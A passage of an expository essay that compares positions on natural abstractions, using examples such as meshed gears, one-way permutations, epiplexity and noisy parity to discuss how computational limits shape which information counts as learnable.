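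Meshed gears are again a difficult case. If one gear has 12 teeth and the other has 25, every tooth of one eventually meets every tooth of the other, because the two numbers have no common factor. The only information that photographs of the two gears share is how far the teeth have moved past the point of contact. The simplest features that capture this have degree 12 in the atoms of the small gear and degree 25 in those of the large one. If each measured angle has a typical error of 1°, these features still have a correlation of 0.89. Theorems about noise stability don't rule this out, because they assume that noise disturbs each variable separately, whereas the atoms of a rigid gear move together.

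Low-degree tools can find this dependence easily in stages. Covariances within each gear reduce its atoms to the cosine and sine of one angle. Searching for a relation between two angles then takes a few hundred tests, one for each pair of frequencies. The case for low-degree tools therefore holds if each block can be simplified separately first, but it does not cover a long parity among unrelated bits in a system that repairs its errors.

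### Abstraction relative to computing power

None of these positions accounts for the computation needed to use information. Erik and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to someone who wants to read it. *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argues that abstractions are useful because computing power is limited, and that an observer who could model every detail of the world would not need them.

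Finzi, Qiu and colleagues turn this idea into a measure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026). *Epiplexity* is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation, and *time-bounded entropy* is the part of the data that stays unpredictable. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule updates a grid of cells, and small patterns emerge that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computation could simulate every cell, while a limited one gains by learning about the patterns. The output of a good pseudorandom generator contains almost nothing that a limited observer can learn, even though a short program produced it.

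The main objection is that such a definition makes abstractions depend on the observer, when the hope was that they would not. Wentworth compares information at a distance to conservation of energy, which holds whether or not anyone calculates it. One answer is that all physical observers are limited, so they may broadly agree about what is feasible. Wentworth has also accepted part of the criticism, and his 2025 update lists the question of which representations of the shared information are natural as an open problem.

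Measurement is a further difficulty. Finzi and colleagues suggest a quick estimate of epiplexity, the area under a network's training curve above its final error. For a noise-free parity of five bits out of 100, a network might stay at one bit of error for 10⁸ observations and then drop to zero. The estimate would be about 10⁸ bits, but it takes only 26 bits to specify which five bits to multiply. (They also give a more rigorous method, which compares two networks.)

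The positions differ most over a noisy parity of ten bits hidden among a thousand. A Gaussian model treats the blocks as independent, a network is unlikely to learn the feature, and a low-degree search stops before degree ten. The data are computationally random to an observer who has to search for the ten bits, but an observer who already knows them can detect the structure.
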